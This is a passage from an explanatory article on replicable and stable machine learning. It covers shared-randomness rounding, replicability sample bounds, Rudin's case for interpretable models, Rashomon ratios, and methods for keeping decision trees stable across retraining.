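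P(A(S; r) = A(S′; r)) ≥ 1 − ρ

where S and S′ are independent samples from the same population and r is the shared randomness. Here ρ is the chance of failure.

One way to make an estimate steadier is to round it to a grid whose position is random. Suppose two branches of a bank estimate the same default rate from separate samples and get 4.9% and 5.1%. They both use the same randomly placed grid, with cells 2 percentage points wide, and each reports the middle of the cell that contains its estimate. The reports differ only if the edge of a cell falls between the two estimates, which has a 10% chance. The drawback is that rounding can move an estimate by up to one percentage point.

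To keep the same accuracy, the branches need finer cells, so their estimates must be closer together. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that for estimating a proportion, this multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1/ρ², where ρ is the allowed probability of disagreement. Agreement 90% of the time takes roughly 100 times as many examples as a single estimate, and 99% takes roughly 10,000 times as many.

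They also give a method for linear classifiers, which requires the true boundary to leave a gap between the classes. By their bound, halving the gap multiplies the number of examples the method needs by about 350.

Learning a steady threshold on the real line remains impossible even with shared randomness, because the learner doesn't know the scale. Incomes might be spread from 0 to 100,000, or almost all might be between 50,000 and 50,001, and a grid fine enough for the second population is far too fine for the first. A guaranteed gap between the classes helps because the learner can use it to choose the grid's spacing.

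Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, therefore ask for less. They allow the two thresholds to differ, as long as they disagree on no more than a share γ of inputs, with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. If the error rate must also be within α of the best threshold's, then up to logarithmic factors the number of examples required is about

1/γ² + 1/(ρ²α²)

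With γ = 0.01 and ρ = α = 0.1, this comes to about 20,000. Reducing the share of disputed inputs from 1% to 0.5% raises it to about 50,000. So with enough data, the region of disagreement can become arbitrarily small, although the two boundaries may never coincide.

This is easy when some threshold makes no mistakes, because two accurate thresholds then have to be close together. Label noise makes it harder, because thresholds that are far apart can tie, as 3.5 and 5.5 did in the ten-point example. If the tie holds for the whole population, more data doesn't break it, and the two runs need a shared random choice.

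Fixing the seed of an ordinary neural network doesn't have this effect, because a tiny disturbance can still change many of its predictions. The learner has to use its shared randomness to absorb small differences, as the random grid does. In *Stability is Stable*, Bun and colleagues show one way to build such learners, by converting any differentially private algorithm with a finite number of possible outputs into one that meets the definition of Impagliazzo and colleagues. The new algorithm needs roughly the square of the original number of examples, and it may take impractically long to run.

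### Does a simple model do as well?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published a well-known argument for simple models, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that an explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in places, because a perfectly accurate one could replace the model. She concludes that for decisions about bail or credit, it is safer to use a model that people can understand.

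Rudin also disputes the common belief that such models are less accurate. On carefully prepared tabular data with meaningful features, different methods often perform about equally well. For example, a list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial scoring system the dataset is named after.

In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr look for conditions under which a simple, accurate model must exist. They use the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a family that fit the data almost as well as the best one. Suppose the ratio is 1% for a family of complicated models, and a simpler family within it contains 500 models. If those 500 models were a random sample of the larger family, the chance that none of them fit almost as well as the best one would be 0.99^500,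 or about 0.7%. With a ratio of 0.001%, the chance would be 99.5%. Simple models aren't actually a random sample, so the calculation shows why a high ratio is encouraging but doesn't prove that a good simple model exists.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that developers should also expect simpler models to perform well when they suspect the data is noisy. Across 19 datasets, the paper reports higher Rashomon ratios for simpler families of decision trees and linear classifiers than for more complicated ones. Whether somebody repays a loan depends on much that isn't in the data, so these results suggest that many boundaries, including simple ones, may predict repayment about equally well.

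Photographs are harder to classify with a simple boundary. People rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a cat, so the labels are less noisy and a crude boundary's errors are more noticeable. A single pixel also means too little on its own to be useful in a short rule. Rudin and colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture, such as a bird's beak, with parts of training pictures. A person can follow the comparison, but it still relies on a neural network to determine which parts are alike.

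For language, a simple rule may not be easier to understand, since people in the experiment by Popowski and colleagues failed to predict some simple word counts. A short rule about words may be less useful to a reader than a complicated classifier that detects a familiar idea.

The argument is therefore strongest, and fairly convincing, for tabular data with meaningful features. Some of these datasets need a boundary with sharp jumps, which a short decision tree can represent.

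### Keeping a tree readable and steady

When many models perform almost equally well, it is more likely that one of them is simple, but also that a small change in the data will change which one is chosen. A bank that publishes a readable decision tree may have to publish a very different one next year, with different reasons for refusing the same people.

Bagging makes the switch between near-tied trees less abrupt. In the earlier example with 20 loans, correcting one label switched the tree from debt to income. If the bank trained its trees on bags of ten loans and broke ties at random, about 65% of them would use debt before the correction and 35% after it. An applicant for whom the two splits gave different decisions would still see the outcome change, because the majority had changed. In a much larger file, where one label has less effect on each bag, these percentages would hardly change.

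An ensemble of trees is too large for a person to read. A single tree with three levels of tests has at most eight final boxes and fits on a page. An ensemble of 500 such trees has up to 4,000 boxes, which overlap, and checking one decision by hand can take 1,500 tests. In the cause-of-death study, bagging the tree also lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points. It made the predictions more sensitive to single deletions from the training data, but steadier under much larger changes.

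In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) try to make decision trees more stable while still producing a single tree. They define a distance between trees, use it to measure stability, and make stability one of the training objectives. In six health care case studies, stability improved by 38% on average, and predictive power fell by 4.6%. Readers have less to relearn when the tree stays similar after each update. But a shorter distance between trees isn't the same as fewer changed predictions, since two trees can look different and still classify everyone the same way.

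Edelhertz and colleagues listed 5,497 decision trees that fitted the HELOC training set almost equally well, but these trees gave only 347 different sets of predictions for the test set. The researchers grouped trees with similar predictions, then let the near-tied trees vote. When they removed 1,000 of the 7,844 training records, voting and bagging each reduced the share of changed predictions from 4.1% to 0.5%, with almost no change in accuracy. On an artificial dataset designed to have many near-tied trees, voting reduced the share from 27.5% to 8.0%, but bagging reduced it to 3.3%.

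A vote among trees is as hard to read as a bagged model, but the list could also help a bank keep its published reasons as familiar as possible. After retraining, the bank could look among the trees that make the same predictions on the test set as the new tree and publish the one most like last year's. This wouldn't help people whose predictions changed in the retraining.
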